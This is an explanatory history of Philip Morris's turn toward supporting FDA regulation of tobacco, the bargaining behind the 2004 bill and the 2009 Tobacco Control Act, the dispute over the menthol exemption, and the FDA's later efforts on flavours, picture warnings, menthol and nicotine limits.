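The best-documented motive is public image. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) recounts that in late 1997 Michael Szymanczyk, the chief executive of Philip Morris's American cigarette business, decided that the company was out of alignment with society's expectations. The company then ran a campaign to improve its reputation, with $250 million of advertising. In its own polls, the share of Americans who viewed it favourably rose from 23 per cent in 1999 to 39 per cent a year later.

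FDA regulation became part of this campaign. SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* quotes a March 2001 memo by John Brady of Direct Impact, a public relations firm that had helped Philip Morris fight the McCain bill. Brady wrote that other cigarette makers would probably oppose regulation, which would let Philip Morris stand out as "a good corporate citizen." Because health advocates might not listen to the company itself, he also proposed hiring people who already knew them to win them over. Brady was selling his firm's services, so the memo is better evidence of the advice executives received than of what persuaded them.

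The documents also connect the company's new positions to lawsuits. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) examines why Philip Morris stopped denying that smoking is addictive. The company changed its website in 1999, several weeks after the federal government sued the industry for fraud under a racketeering law. It argued in court that the government could win only if fraud was likely to continue, and that the website now made further fraud impossible. Executives also hoped that warning smokers would make it harder for them to sue. These findings concern addiction rather than the FDA, but a company under federal supervision could make a similar argument about its future conduct.

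Another documented aim was to sell products with lower health risks. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) studied how cigarette makers tried to shape a scientific report on such products. They describe an internal presentation from 1999 that called harm reduction a "critical regulatory issue" and recommended working with regulators on it. The FDA had just asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, how to judge products that might expose smokers to fewer toxic chemicals. Philip Morris hired consultants to help it gain access to the inquiry and offered its scientists' help.

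In 2001 the institute recommended letting companies claim reduced risk if a regulator had first approved the evidence. Few people would believe such a claim from a cigarette maker without official approval, so a regulator could be useful to the companies. Tan and colleagues report that the companies were pleased with the recommendations, but accept that the institute might have made them without any lobbying.

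Claims about other motives rely more on inference. Competitors and many analysts assumed that Philip Morris wanted to protect Marlboro's lead, and R.J. Reynolds called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*, Convenience Store News' summary of a 2003 Wall Street Journal article, reports that some executives wondered whether regulation might strengthen Philip Morris's dominance. This is press reporting, and the published document studies contain less about this motive than about image.

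In *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?*, PR Watch claims that the company meant to transfer legal liability for cigarettes to the FDA. Philip Morris did want the agency to take over informing the public, but the claim about liability is PR Watch's interpretation. Critics also suspected that the company wanted smokers to feel reassured. Philip Morris's own research had found that 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. The company therefore knew about this risk to public health and went ahead anyway, but the finding doesn't show that its purpose was to mislead smokers.

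### Was the change real?

Philip Morris gave more straightforward reasons in public, which are easier to believe because they were also self-interested. Cheap brands such as Bronco and Roger were taking its customers, and it said regulation would create uniform standards for every manufacturer. In June 2003 Szymanczyk said that without the FDA the company had no "accepted and official external process to review our work." Above all, according to Convenience Store News, the company wanted predictability, because uncertainty hurt its share price. Predictability had also been one of the companies' main aims in the 1997 settlement.

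The company's conduct had changed in some ways. *Philip Morris Image a Tough Sell* (Los Angeles Times, December 2004) notes that it had stopped advertising its brands in magazines, which no other major cigarette maker had done voluntarily. Its television commercials said that smoking is dangerous and addictive. California's attorney general said it had kept to the Master Settlement Agreement much better than some of its rivals. Steven Parrish, the executive who had called the 1997 deal "a bitter pill", denied that any of this was a public relations strategy but admitted that longtime critics would not believe him.

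They had reasons for doubt. The month before, Philip Morris and its parent, now called Altria, had spent $1.35 million trying to defeat a tobacco tax in Oklahoma. The company had also fought smoking bans in Idaho and New York earlier in the year, although it said it would stop. Taxes and smoking bans reduce smoking, so the company was still resisting the measures that most directly threatened its sales. It had accepted regulation of how it made and marketed cigarettes, which was a real but narrower change.

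Some advocates came to believe that this narrower change was real. Scott Ballin, formerly of the American Heart Association, sensed that executives were doing "internal soul-searching." Paul Billings, the American Lung Association's chief lobbyist, was cynical at first, but by 2002 he thought Philip Morris had genuinely changed its policy. Even so, two years later he still called it "an evil company" and saw no benefit in working with it.

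### The bargaining that produced the 2004 bill

Philip Morris began by lobbying Congress, often secretly. According to Barker, who relies on McDaniel and Malone's research, the company criticised two early FDA bills in public while privately gathering support for them, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms. It also showed Republicans polls in which suburban swing voters favoured regulation.

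The company had firm requirements. A draft bill in 2000 would have ended federal preemption of some state-law damages claims, apparently the same protection the Supreme Court had recognised in Cipollone. John Scruggs, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist (not the Dick Scruggs who represented Mississippi in 1997), told congressional staff that the company would "do everything in our power to kill this bill" and any other like it. Philip Morris was now defending an existing limit on lawsuits, whereas in 1997 the companies had wanted new ones.

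Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004) gives the fullest account of what followed. In November 2001 Parrish wrote to Ballin to propose talks with health advocates about drafting a bill, acknowledging that tobacco companies had "not always been good listeners." Around the same time, Matthew Myers, by then president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, was concluding that advocates would never get regulation without a new strategy.

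Philip Morris also needed the support of tobacco farmers, who had influence with southern members of Congress. When Scruggs visited a Kentucky warehouse in March 2002, several farmers were wearing caps that read "Keep FDA off the Farm!", which Philip Morris had given out a few years earlier. The company won the farmers over by linking regulation to the end of an old federal subsidy programme, which they badly wanted. The Senate's version of the bill eventually included a $10 billion buyout.

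Senator Judd Gregg, who had led the effort to remove the McCain bill's liability cap, tried to broker a deal in 2003. His draft allowed the FDA to eliminate nicotine but prohibited any change that would "directly or indirectly" ban cigarettes. These provisions were hard to reconcile, because cigarettes without nicotine might sell so badly that requiring them would amount to a ban. The talks collapsed at the start of October. Philip Morris blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA have the power to ban cigarettes for adults. In a statement from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Myers called this "completely false" and said health groups had offered clear compromise language because they did not want a ban. If both sides were sincere, they probably disagreed over how much else a clause against bans would prevent the FDA from doing.

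Senator Mike DeWine of Ohio then quietly restarted the negotiations. His staff consulted several national health organisations, but few advocates would deal with Philip Morris directly. The Campaign did, without telling its allies. Its representatives spoke to company lobbyists several times and met them at least once. Neither side wanted to call first, so intermediaries set up the calls. Meanwhile, the company was defending itself against the government's racketeering suit in a courthouse a few blocks away.

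Michael Givel, a political scientist quoted by PR Watch, dated secret negotiations between the company and the Campaign to November 2001. Roll Call describes only the letter to Ballin in that month and places the direct talks two years later, as part of DeWine's effort.

DeWine and Edward Kennedy introduced the resulting bill in the Senate in May 2004, and Henry Waxman and Tom Davis of Virginia introduced an identical one in the House. The table compares the bill with what health groups had demanded in March 2000 and with the position in Berlind's paper.

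| | Health groups, 2000 | Philip Morris, 1998 | The 2004 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ingredients | FDA can reduce or eliminate them | No major design changes ordered by an agency | FDA can order their removal |
| Nicotine | FDA can reduce or eliminate it | No major design changes ordered by an agency | FDA can reduce it, but only Congress can require zero |
| Ban on cigarettes | Not among their demands | Only Congress could impose one | Only Congress can impose one |
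| Marketing to minors | FDA authority over sales and advertising | Opposed to the FDA's 1996 rule | Restores the 1996 rule |

Each side had protected what mattered most to it. Philip Morris kept the right to sell cigarettes containing nicotine to adults, along with its existing protection from some lawsuits. The Campaign insisted on real FDA power over the product and its marketing. William Corr, the Campaign's second-ranking official, said "We have not wavered" and that only Philip Morris had changed its position. The company had conceded more, on ingredients and on the 1996 rule. But in 2000 the health groups had called the FDA chapter of the McCain bill the minimum they would accept, and that chapter would have let the agency eliminate nicotine. How much they lost by giving up that power depends on how far the FDA could still reduce nicotine, since a cigarette with very little of it might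 not be addictive.

The Senate attached the bill to a corporate tax measure, but House and Senate negotiators removed it in October. The Senate then passed the bill separately by voice vote, but it failed in the House. Its sponsors reintroduced it in March 2005.

### From proof of sincerity to a shared bill

In March 2000, health groups were openly suspicious of Philip Morris's reversal. Five of them set the company three tests in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups Call on Philip Morris to Support Meaningful FDA Regulation* (2000): stop contesting the FDA's jurisdiction whatever the Supreme Court decided, support the FDA provisions of the McCain bill, and end marketing that reached children, including the Marlboro Man. M. Cass Wheeler of the Heart Association thought the announcement was "yet another public relations ploy."

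By 2004 Philip Morris had only partly met these tests. It supported a bill much like the one they had named and had stopped advertising in the magazines they complained about. But Marlboro was still the favourite brand of about half of teenage smokers, a larger share than among smokers in general. Although the company had not proved its sincerity, the Campaign no longer required it to do so.

The Campaign's situation had changed more than its opinion of the company. In early 2000 its allies still hoped the Supreme Court would uphold the FDA's authority. Once that hope was gone, they needed votes in Congress, which Republicans controlled from 2003. Philip Morris could bring lobbyists and the support of farmers, and its backing would divide the industry. This time its support did not depend on a ban on class actions or a cap on damages, which had split the movement in 1997. Ballin thought advocates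 who held out for a perfect bill were "never going to get it."

A statute would also bind Philip Morris whatever its motives, so the wording mattered more than the company's sincerity. Myers had made a similar point in 2000, when he said the real test was whether a law would protect "the health of the public, not the profits of Philip Morris." The argument is sound as long as the company's motives have not shaped the wording. Michael Siegel, a professor of public health at Boston University, believed they had. He saw no reason for a health group to accept compromises except to keep Philip Morris's support. Other advocates resented the private talks, as they had in 1997, and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights again had no part in them.

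Supporters of the bill were careful about how they described the company. "Philip Morris is the opponent," Corr said. In October 2004 an Altria executive told an audience at Berkeley that the company had "partnered with" the Campaign and the cancer, lung and heart charities. After activists sent many angry emails, the heads of all four groups wrote to Altria's chairman to demand that the company stop "trying to borrow legitimacy from our reputations." Parrish apologised for an "inadvertent misstatement."

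## The 2009 Act and the second division among health advocates

The bill that Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had negotiated did not pass in 2005 or 2006. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 15 February 2007, soon after Democrats took control of Congress, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act (the 2009 Act). Health advocates divided over it, as they had over the 1997 settlement. This time the cancer, heart and lung charities all supported it, and most opponents were academics, individual doctors and smaller groups.

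### How the law works

Like the McCain bill, the 2009 Act put tobacco in a separate chapter of food and drug law, where the FDA considers whether a measure is "appropriate for the protection of the public health" rather than whether cigarettes are safe and effective. Much of the chapter's other language came from the rules for drugs and medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). The chapter covered cigarettes, rolling tobacco and smokeless tobacco from the start, and the FDA can extend it to other tobacco products by regulation.

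The FDA's greatest power is to set product standards. It can order companies to reduce or remove harmful substances, and it can cut nicotine to any level above zero. Before issuing a standard, it must weigh the effect on the whole population, including people who might quit and people who might start. Glantz and colleagues, who listed the law's good and bad provisions a month after it passed, noted that the FDA must also consider whether companies can technically comply and whether the standard would create significant demand for contraband. It must choose a starting date that limits economic loss as far as public health allows, and invite the Secretary of Agriculture to comment.

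Glantz and colleagues thought these requirements would be "fertile ground for years of lawsuits." Their worry was reasonable, but the conditions are much lighter than those in the 1997 settlement. The FDA must consider the risk of a black market but does not have to prove that none would develop, and it can use ordinary rulemaking.

Only Congress can ban all cigarettes or require zero nicotine, and the FDA cannot make tobacco available only on prescription. Philip Morris had insisted on keeping the right to sell cigarettes with nicotine to adults, yet Glantz and colleagues did not think these limits on the FDA gave the industry any fundamental long-term advantage. One reason may be that reducing nicotine to a very low level is almost as good as eliminating it. At an October 2007 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control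 Act* (2008), addiction researcher Jack Henningfield testified that nicotine is no longer addictive below a certain threshold, although he advised the FDA not to begin with such a drastic cut.

Other provisions took effect without a new product standard:

- **Flavours.** Cigarettes could no longer taste of fruit, sweets or spices from September 2009. Menthol was exempt.
- **Marketing.** The FDA had to reissue its 1996 rule on sales and advertising to minors, and it can add further limits if the First Amendment allows them. Companies cannot hand out free smokeless tobacco at football or baseball games, though Congress left them room to do so at rodeos and stock car races.
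- **Warnings.** Large new warnings with pictures would cover the top half of the front and back of each pack.
- **Health claims.** Companies had to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". They can claim that a product is less harmful only if the FDA has approved the evidence.
- **Fees.** Manufacturers and importers pay for the FDA's tobacco work in proportion to their market share.

Products on sale on 15 February 2007, the day the sponsors introduced the bill, can stay on sale without premarket review, so Marlboro and the other established brands did not need the FDA's permission to continue. A company with a newer product must apply to the FDA, and the U.S. Code requires the application to include everything known about the product's health risks, its ingredients and how the company makes it. A product sufficiently like one already on the market on the 2007 date can take an easier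 route, called substantial equivalence. Some products launched in the first 21 months after enactment could also go on sale without waiting for clearance.

The Act took away states' power to set their own rules on what a cigarette contains or how companies make and label it, except to prevent fires. States can still tax tobacco, restrict or prohibit its sale, and ban smoking in public places. Congress also repealed part of the federal bar on state advertising rules, so states and cities can now limit when, where and how companies advertise cigarettes, though not the content of the advertisements. This mattered because the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) had ended large billboards but still allowed signs of up to 14 square feet, even next to a school.

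Glantz and colleagues welcomed the change on advertising but objected to the preemption of state product rules. They noted that states had required cigarettes less likely to start fires while the industry was blocking federal action, and they feared that the law would stop states from treating cigarette butts as toxic waste. William Corr of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had told the House hearing that the FDA regulated food, drugs and devices under a single national standard. Both points are sound, and how much harm preemption does depends on whether the FDA uses the powers that states gave up. The Act did not preempt the local smoking bans that advocates had worked hardest to protect.

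### The votes of 2008 and 2009

The House passed the bill on 30 July 2008 by 326 votes to 102, enough to override a veto (KFF Health News, *House Approves Bill Allowing FDA To Regulate Tobacco*). The Bush White House and some senators from tobacco states opposed it, and the Senate did not vote on it that year.

The new administration strongly supported the bill. The House passed it again on 2 April 2009, by 298 votes to 112. The Senate approved an almost identical version on 11 June by 79 to 17, and the House accepted that version the next day by 307 to 97. Eleven years earlier, supporters of the McCain bill had failed to get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate.

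### The case for the bill

Representative Henry Waxman told the House hearing that more than 500 organisations supported the bill. Their main argument was that existing measures were no longer enough. Risa Lavizzo-Mourey was president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which had been the Campaign's main funder when it opened. She testified that youth smoking had fallen by 37 per cent since 1997 but that progress had stalled, with nearly one in four high-school students still smoking. The MSA had restricted less than a fifth of tobacco marketing. Between 1998 and 2005 the major companies nearly doubled their marketing spending, from $6.9 billion to $13.4 billion a year.

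Supporters also argued that a permanent regulator could respond to tactics nobody had foreseen. Their favourite example was Camel No. 9, which R.J. Reynolds had launched earlier that year in a black box with pink trim. The company promoted it in fashion magazines and gave away lip balm and jewellery for mobile phones. A settlement or statute can ban a known campaign such as Joe Camel, but it cannot list every campaign a company might think of later. Corr said the FDA could restrict colours and words if it had evidence that they attracted young people.

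Joe Barton of Texas, the senior Republican on the full committee, blamed the lack of progress on the states. He cited figures showing that they had spent only about 3.5 per cent of recent settlement money on tobacco control, and he wanted Congress to insist that they spend more. His criticism was fair, but more money for state programmes would not have given anyone the power to check a claim that a cigarette was less harmful. Corr testified that "light" cigarettes had not reduced disease and had deterred millions of smokers from quitting.

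The Institute of Medicine had also recommended FDA regulation in 2007. Richard Bonnie, a law professor who spoke for its committee, defended the strict test for health claims against the argument that it would discourage companies from developing safer products. After consulting economists, the committee concluded that the test might increase competition, particularly from small companies trying to develop such products.

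### Whether regulation would reassure smokers

Alan Blum, a family doctor who directed a centre for the study of tobacco at the University of Alabama, told the same hearing that the bill was "a godsend for Philip Morris." He said that because the FDA was supposed to ensure the safety of medicines, smokers would take its involvement as a sign that cigarettes had become safer. Drawing on an argument by Michael Siegel, the Boston University professor who had criticised the 2004 bill, he warned that people who heard a company had removed one or two carcinogens would assume that someone was dealing with the problem, although dozens would remain. Blum predicted that more people would smoke if the bill passed than if it failed.

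The U.S. Congress tried to meet this objection in the Act itself. *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control and Federal Retirement Reform* (2009) includes a finding that consumers are likely to be misled if companies say the FDA has inspected or approved their products, and it forbids companies to make such statements to consumers. Glantz and colleagues doubted that the ban would survive in court, because the First Amendment may protect a true statement that the FDA regulates cigarettes. They noted that Michael Szymanczyk, who by then ran Philip Morris's parent company, had raised First Amendment reservations in his letter endorsing the bill.

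Even a valid ban on such statements could not stop smokers from learning elsewhere that the FDA regulates cigarettes. Philip Morris's polling had suggested that many people would draw the wrong conclusion from this. But Blum did not estimate how many people would smoke as a result, and other parts of the law would give smokers less reason to feel reassured, by putting a picture of disease on every pack and removing the word "light".

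Blum and other critics also doubted that the FDA could make cigarettes less deadly. Blum told the House that smoke contains thousands of poisons, that nobody had shown that removing any of them would save lives, and that studies to find out would take decades. The tobacco documents researcher Anne Landman wrote for PR Watch that the bill would turn the FDA into a research department for the industry. The companies had secretly tried to make safer cigarettes and had evidently failed.

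Henningfield replied that an old-fashioned rifle can kill, but modern cigarettes were more like armour-piercing bullets because companies had engineered them to increase addiction. A regulator could at least reverse some of that engineering. Corr added that the bill did not order the FDA to change any ingredient, but only gave it the authority to act on good evidence. Henningfield's reply is more convincing for nicotine than for the many poisons in smoke. If cigarettes were not addictive, far fewer people would keep smoking them, and the FDA would not need to know which poison does the most harm.

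Blum thought the search for a safe cigarette was foolish, but other critics thought the bill did too little to move smokers to less harmful products. One of them, Scott Ballin, formerly of the Heart Association, supported FDA regulation but wanted stronger incentives for companies to develop alternatives to cigarettes. He proposed regulating all tobacco and nicotine products together, according to their relative risks.

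### The racketeering judgment and the industry's seats

In August 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the government's 1999 fraud suit that Philip Morris and other companies had violated the federal racketeering law. She concluded that they were still marketing to young people and were likely to continue breaking the law. An appeals court unanimously upheld her ruling on 22 May 2009, two days after a Senate committee approved the bill. The appeals judges wrote that the companies had known their statements were false and had intended to deceive.

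The 2009 Act cites this judgment, but it also gives the companies a formal role in regulation. It creates a 12-member scientific committee to advise the FDA on tobacco, with three nonvoting seats for representatives of manufacturers and growers. Before the FDA issues a rule, it must give the committee a chance to comment.

Glantz and colleagues thought that companies with such a record had no place on the committee, and there was a good precedent for their objection. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute had set up a working group on smoking that included industry representatives. Judge Kessler found that the companies had used it to follow the government's plans and had worked to neutralise its efforts to test cigarettes on animals. Glantz and colleagues also argued that the seats violated an international treaty on tobacco control, under which governments promise to keep the industry out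 of health policy. The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it, so it did not yet bind Congress. Glantz and colleagues worried that cigarette companies would cite the American law in countries that had ratified the treaty.

The industry representatives cannot vote, and other FDA committees include industry members on the same terms, as Glantz and colleagues acknowledged. Companies therefore could not control the committee, but their access was still a concern because members of the earlier working group had gained a great deal simply by being present. However, companies can comment on proposed FDA rules and challenge them in court whether or not they have seats. The seats were probably less important than the critics suggested, and Congress could have removed them without weakening the law.

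### Whether the FDA could do the job

Andrew von Eschenbach, the FDA commissioner under President Bush, did not want the agency to take on tobacco regulation. In a written statement, parts of which a Republican member read at the House hearing, he supported the goal of reducing tobacco use but warned that the bill might undermine the agency's public health role. He also thought parts of the bill would be extremely difficult to carry out and was concerned about resources. Blum called the FDA "the wrong agency at the wrong time." The day before Blum testified, delegates of the American Academy of Family Physicians had voted to withdraw its endorsement of the bill until Congress strengthened it.

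Barton complained that nothing in the bill gave the FDA more resources or expertise. He was wrong about the money. Waxman pointed out in the next speech that the industry's fees would pay for the programme. Corr added that a new centre with its own staff would stop tobacco from distracting the FDA from its work on food and drugs. He also argued that no other agency could do better. Some opponents of the bill preferred the Federal Trade Commission, but Corr noted that the commission described itself as an agency of lawyers and economists.

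The fees were a good answer to the complaint about cost, although Glantz and colleagues noted that they would stop rising with inflation after 2019. Expertise was harder to supply. Barton objected that "appropriate for the protection of the public health" had no legal history, and health officials had made a similar complaint about the McCain bill. A new centre would have to decide what the phrase meant while companies prepared to challenge its decisions. But any other agency would have faced the same difficulty, because the Supreme Court's 2000 decision had ruled out using drug law and any workable statute would have needed a new test.

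### Terms that predated the 2008 election

Glantz and colleagues' most persuasive criticism was about timing. The sponsors had settled the basic terms several years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to control Washington for a long time. By 2009 the president was a Democrat who supported regulation, his party had large majorities in Congress, and an appeals court had upheld a ruling that the companies were racketeers. But the bill's advocates did not use these changes to demand better terms.

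The final votes give this criticism some support. The bill won 79 votes in the Senate, 19 more than it needed to end debate, so a stronger version could have lost some votes and still passed. But some of those 79 senators may have voted yes because the largest cigarette company had agreed to the bill, and nobody tested how many would have backed a stronger one if the company had opposed it.

The terms were not completely fixed either. In his statement to the 2007 hearing, Szymanczyk described warnings that would cover at least 30 per cent of the front and back of the pack. The final law raised this to half and required pictures. Congress could evidently strengthen the bill and still pass it, which makes it harder to defend the provisions it left alone, the most important of which concerned menthol.

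### The dispute over menthol

Menthol, a mint flavouring that cools the mouth and masks the harshness of smoke, was in more than a quarter of the cigarettes sold in the United States. About three-quarters of African American smokers chose menthol brands. The flavours the bill did ban were much rarer.

Saul (2008) reported in *Black Group Turns Away From Bill On Smoking* that people considered the menthol exemption crucial to winning the support of Philip Morris, which made Marlboro Menthol, the second-largest menthol brand after Lorillard's Newport. In *Senator Admits FDA Legislation Supporters Accepted Compromise to Appease Philip Morris* (2008), Siegel argued that someone close to the negotiations had admitted that this was the exemption's purpose. Siegel was a committed opponent of the bill, but some of its supporters in Congress also said they had needed the exemption to gain support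 for the legislation, according to KFF Health News' *New York Times Examines Congressional Black Caucus’ Position on Tobacco Regulation Bill*.

The National African American Tobacco Prevention Network accepted the compromise at first but withdrew its support on 29 May 2008, after publicity about the exemption angered its members. William Robinson, its executive director, said they were "just livid" and that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had given him "weak and flimsy" excuses. Siegel's *NAATPN Withdraws Support for FDA Tobacco Legislation* (2008) called it the first group to leave the Campaign's coalition, although the family doctors' delegates had voted to withdraw their endorsement the previous October.

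A week later, seven former health secretaries from both parties wrote to Congress to demand a ban on menthol. One of them, Joseph Califano, said the bill was "clearly putting black children in the back of the bus," according to CorpWatch's *US*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Louis Sullivan, who had helped stop R.J. Reynolds from marketing a menthol brand to Black smokers in 1990, also signed.

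Supporters answered on practical grounds that the bill needed the menthol exemption to pass and that the FDA could ban menthol later. Califano replied, correctly, that this would take years of administrative procedure and litigation.

The other answer was that an immediate ban might be bad policy. Waxman said that many adults smoked only menthol cigarettes and that public health experts had advised him to leave the decision to the FDA. Matthew Myers, the Campaign's president, said a ban would harm public health, according to PR Watch's *Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids Tries to Explain "Menthol Loophole" in FDA Bill*. Sullivan called this "poppycock" and said he would expect such a statement from a tobacco company.

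Waxman's concern had some basis. A sudden menthol ban could have caused, on a smaller scale, the withdrawal and black market that the FDA had feared in 1996 from a full ban. Research in 2008 was also inconclusive on whether menthol made cigarettes more addictive. But these were reasons to delay a ban and help menthol smokers quit, not to leave menthol out altogether without even setting a later date. Congress more likely did that to win Philip Morris's support.

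Black lawmakers and supporters of the bill each disagreed among themselves about the menthol exemption. Some members of the Congressional Black Caucus wanted to ban menthol or narrow the exemption, while others feared that any change would endanger the legislation. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2008) supported the bill but urged senators to remove the exemption. Siegel complained in *Tobacco-Free Kids and Other Health Groups Actively Working to Protect Cigarette Sales* (2008) that the Campaign and the heart and lung charities were resisting such an amendment.

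Congress kept the exemption but told the new scientific committee to study menthol. *Introduction* (Hoffman 2011), an FDA scientist's preface to a set of research papers, quotes the instruction, which required the committee to report within a year of its creation on how menthol cigarettes affected public health, including among children and African Americans. Congress did not tell the FDA what to do with the report.

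### Opposition from Reynolds and Lorillard

Philip Morris's main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, as did most other cigarette companies. Corr told the House that some companies said they could not meet the FDA's requirements, and others said that marketing restrictions would help the market leader. The flavour ban also covered products such as Reynolds's Twista Lime and Warm Winter Toffee, but allowed Marlboro Menthol to stay on sale.

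Lorillard opposed the bill even though the menthol exemption protected Newport, its leading brand. The bill also gave the FDA the power to ban menthol later, which was a greater threat to Lorillard than to Philip Morris.

Szymanczyk denied that the bill would favour any company and said that some brands had gained market share despite the MSA's advertising limits. Corr argued that for public health the size of the whole market mattered, not how companies divided it. Congress had given the charge some attention. The version of the bill in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report, *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2008), had a section headed "Tobacco industry concentration", but the final law has no section with that title.

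The competitors' opposition helped supporters answer the charge that they were promoting an industry bill. It did not disprove the charge, because a law can harm most companies in an industry and still benefit the largest.

### What had changed since 1997

The Act differed from the 1997 deal mainly in giving the companies no new liability protection. One clause leaves pending lawsuits unaffected, and another preserves state product liability law. Congress also specified that the Act set no precedent for any other industry.

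| | 1997 settlement | 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Class actions | Banned | No change |
| Punitive damages | Banned for past conduct | No change |
| Yearly cap on payments to plaintiffs | $2 billion, rising to $5 billion | None |
| Industry payments | $368.5 billion over 25 years | Fees to fund the FDA's tobacco work |
| Look-back penalties | Up to $2 billion a year | None |
| Nicotine | Gradual reduction, with elimination possible after 12 years | Reduction to any level above zero |
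| State rules on cigarette advertising | Existing federal bar stays | Limits on time, place and manner allowed |

Removing liability protection made it much easier for former opponents of a deal to support the bill. The American Lung Association, the only large national charity to reject the 1997 settlement outright, now supported the bill alongside the Campaign, the Cancer Society and the Heart Association. Waxman, a leading critic of the industry in 1997, sponsored it. The family doctors' academy had belonged to ENACT, the coalition willing to consider some liability protection, but its delegates withdrew their endorsement of the bill in 2007. Glantz and William Godshall of Smokefree Pennsylvania opposed both deals, and Blum repeated to the House Godshall's doubts about regulating hundreds of cigarette brands.

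Some critics still thought the companies would gain in court. Landman argued that the law would shift responsibility for the dangers of smoking to the FDA. Glantz and colleagues thought the 1998 paper by a Philip Morris lawyer expressed a similar hope. The Act's text does not shift liability, but a company could still try to impress a jury by saying it had followed the FDA's rules, as cigarette makers had done with warning labels for decades. This defense would benefit the companies much less than a ban on class actions.

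Because the bill had no liability protection, more of the disagreement was about terms that Congress could change. The African American network, the family doctors and the former health secretaries wanted a stronger bill. Blum and Landman had objections that amendments could not easily meet. Blum did not want the FDA to regulate tobacco at all, and Landman distrusted any law that Philip Morris wanted. She called it practically an axiom that whatever helps the company's profits is bad for public health. This has some value as a warning, but it is a poor test of a law, because a company can benefit from lower risk even while it sells fewer cigarettes, as investors expected in 1997.

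The bill also revived the complaint about secrecy. Landman listed people who were not invited to help write it, including former Surgeons General, scholars of industry documents and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. PR Watch asked the Campaign about the private talks with Philip Morris and was referred to the Campaign's website and the bill's Senate sponsors.

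## What the FDA did with its new powers

By December 2026 the FDA had regulated tobacco for more than 17 years but had yet to put into force a product standard of its own for cigarettes. The only limit on what a cigarette may contain was the flavour ban that Congress had written into the 2009 Act. The FDA did try to use its other powers, with these results:

| Measure | First attempt | What followed | Position in December 2026 |
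|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour ban | Took effect in September 2009 | A trade dispute with Indonesia | In force, with menthol exempt |
| Picture warnings | Rule of 2011 | Struck down in 2012, reissued in 2020, blocked again | Old text warnings remain |
| Menthol ban | Proposed in 2022 | Withdrawn in January 2025 | No federal ban |
| Nicotine limit | Proposed in January 2025 | Comments closed in September 2025 | No limit in force |

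### Flavours and marketing

The flavour ban took effect on time because it left the FDA little to decide. *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use* (Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko, 2017) used national student surveys to estimate that the ban made teenagers 17 per cent less likely to smoke cigarettes. But young smokers became more likely to choose menthol, and more teenagers used cigars and pipes, which the ban did not cover. Overall tobacco use fell by only about 6 per cent.

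Indonesia, which exported clove cigarettes, complained to the World Trade Organization that the United States had banned them but still allowed menthol cigarettes, which American companies sold. Indonesia won in 2012, but Congress did not change the law.

The FDA reissued its 1996 marketing rule in 2010. R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and others challenged much of the Act under the First Amendment, but Philip Morris did not join them. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld most of the Act, including the bans on brand sponsorship and branded merchandise, but rejected the rule that limited many advertisements to black text on white. The court also upheld the ban on telling consumers that FDA regulation makes a product safer. Glantz and colleagues had doubted that this ban would survive.

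Companies dropped the word "light" in 2010 but kept the pack colours that smokers associated with it. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

### Picture warnings

The FDA issued its first picture warnings in June 2011, pairing each of the nine statements in the Act with an image and adding a helpline number for people trying to quit. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would directly reduce smoking. Willett (2026) notes in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, an opinion for another appeals court, that the Washington court later overruled part of that decision, but the change came too late for the 2011 warnings.

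The agency did not propose replacements until August 2019, to meet a court deadline that health groups had won by suing over the delay. It issued the final rule in March 2020. This time the FDA said it aimed to improve public understanding of the risks rather than reduce smoking, so it no longer had to prove that pictures make people quit.

The FDA also replaced seven of Congress's nine warning statements with nine of its own, for a total of eleven. Reynolds, Liggett and other companies sued in Texas. A judge ruled for them on First Amendment grounds in 2022, but an appeals court reversed that decision in March 2024 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In January 2025 the judge postponed the rule, finding that the FDA probably had no authority to require more than nine warnings or to rewrite them. On 18 August 2026 the appeals court upheld the postponement solely because the rule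 required more than nine warnings.

Philip Morris had endorsed the Act that called for these warnings, but it joined Georgia retailers in a second suit to block the warnings. Judge Lisa Wood threw out the whole rule in 2025 because the FDA had not published all the raw data behind it, even though publishing the data might not have changed anything, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia judge scraps FDA rule for cigarette packaging* (2025). She rejected every other challenge, including those to the FDA's authority. The FDA appealed, and the case was still pending when Willett wrote.

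Packs therefore still carry the small Surgeon General's warnings that the Act was meant to replace. Even the nine new statements are not in use, because that part of the Act takes effect only 15 months after the FDA issues a valid picture rule (Tobacco Law Blog, *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit*, 2025). In 2009 Glantz and colleagues called the existing labels the weakest in the world and counted the new ones among the Act's clear gains.

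Glantz and colleagues also correctly predicted years of lawsuits, but they expected companies to exploit the conditions that Congress had attached to product standards, such as the risk of contraband. The warnings failed for other reasons, some of which the FDA could have avoided. A new rule would probably have a better chance in court if it paired pictures with Congress's own nine statements and disclosed all its data, since the Texas appeals court has already found that the 2020 pictures do not violate the First Amendment.

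### Menthol and the advisory committee

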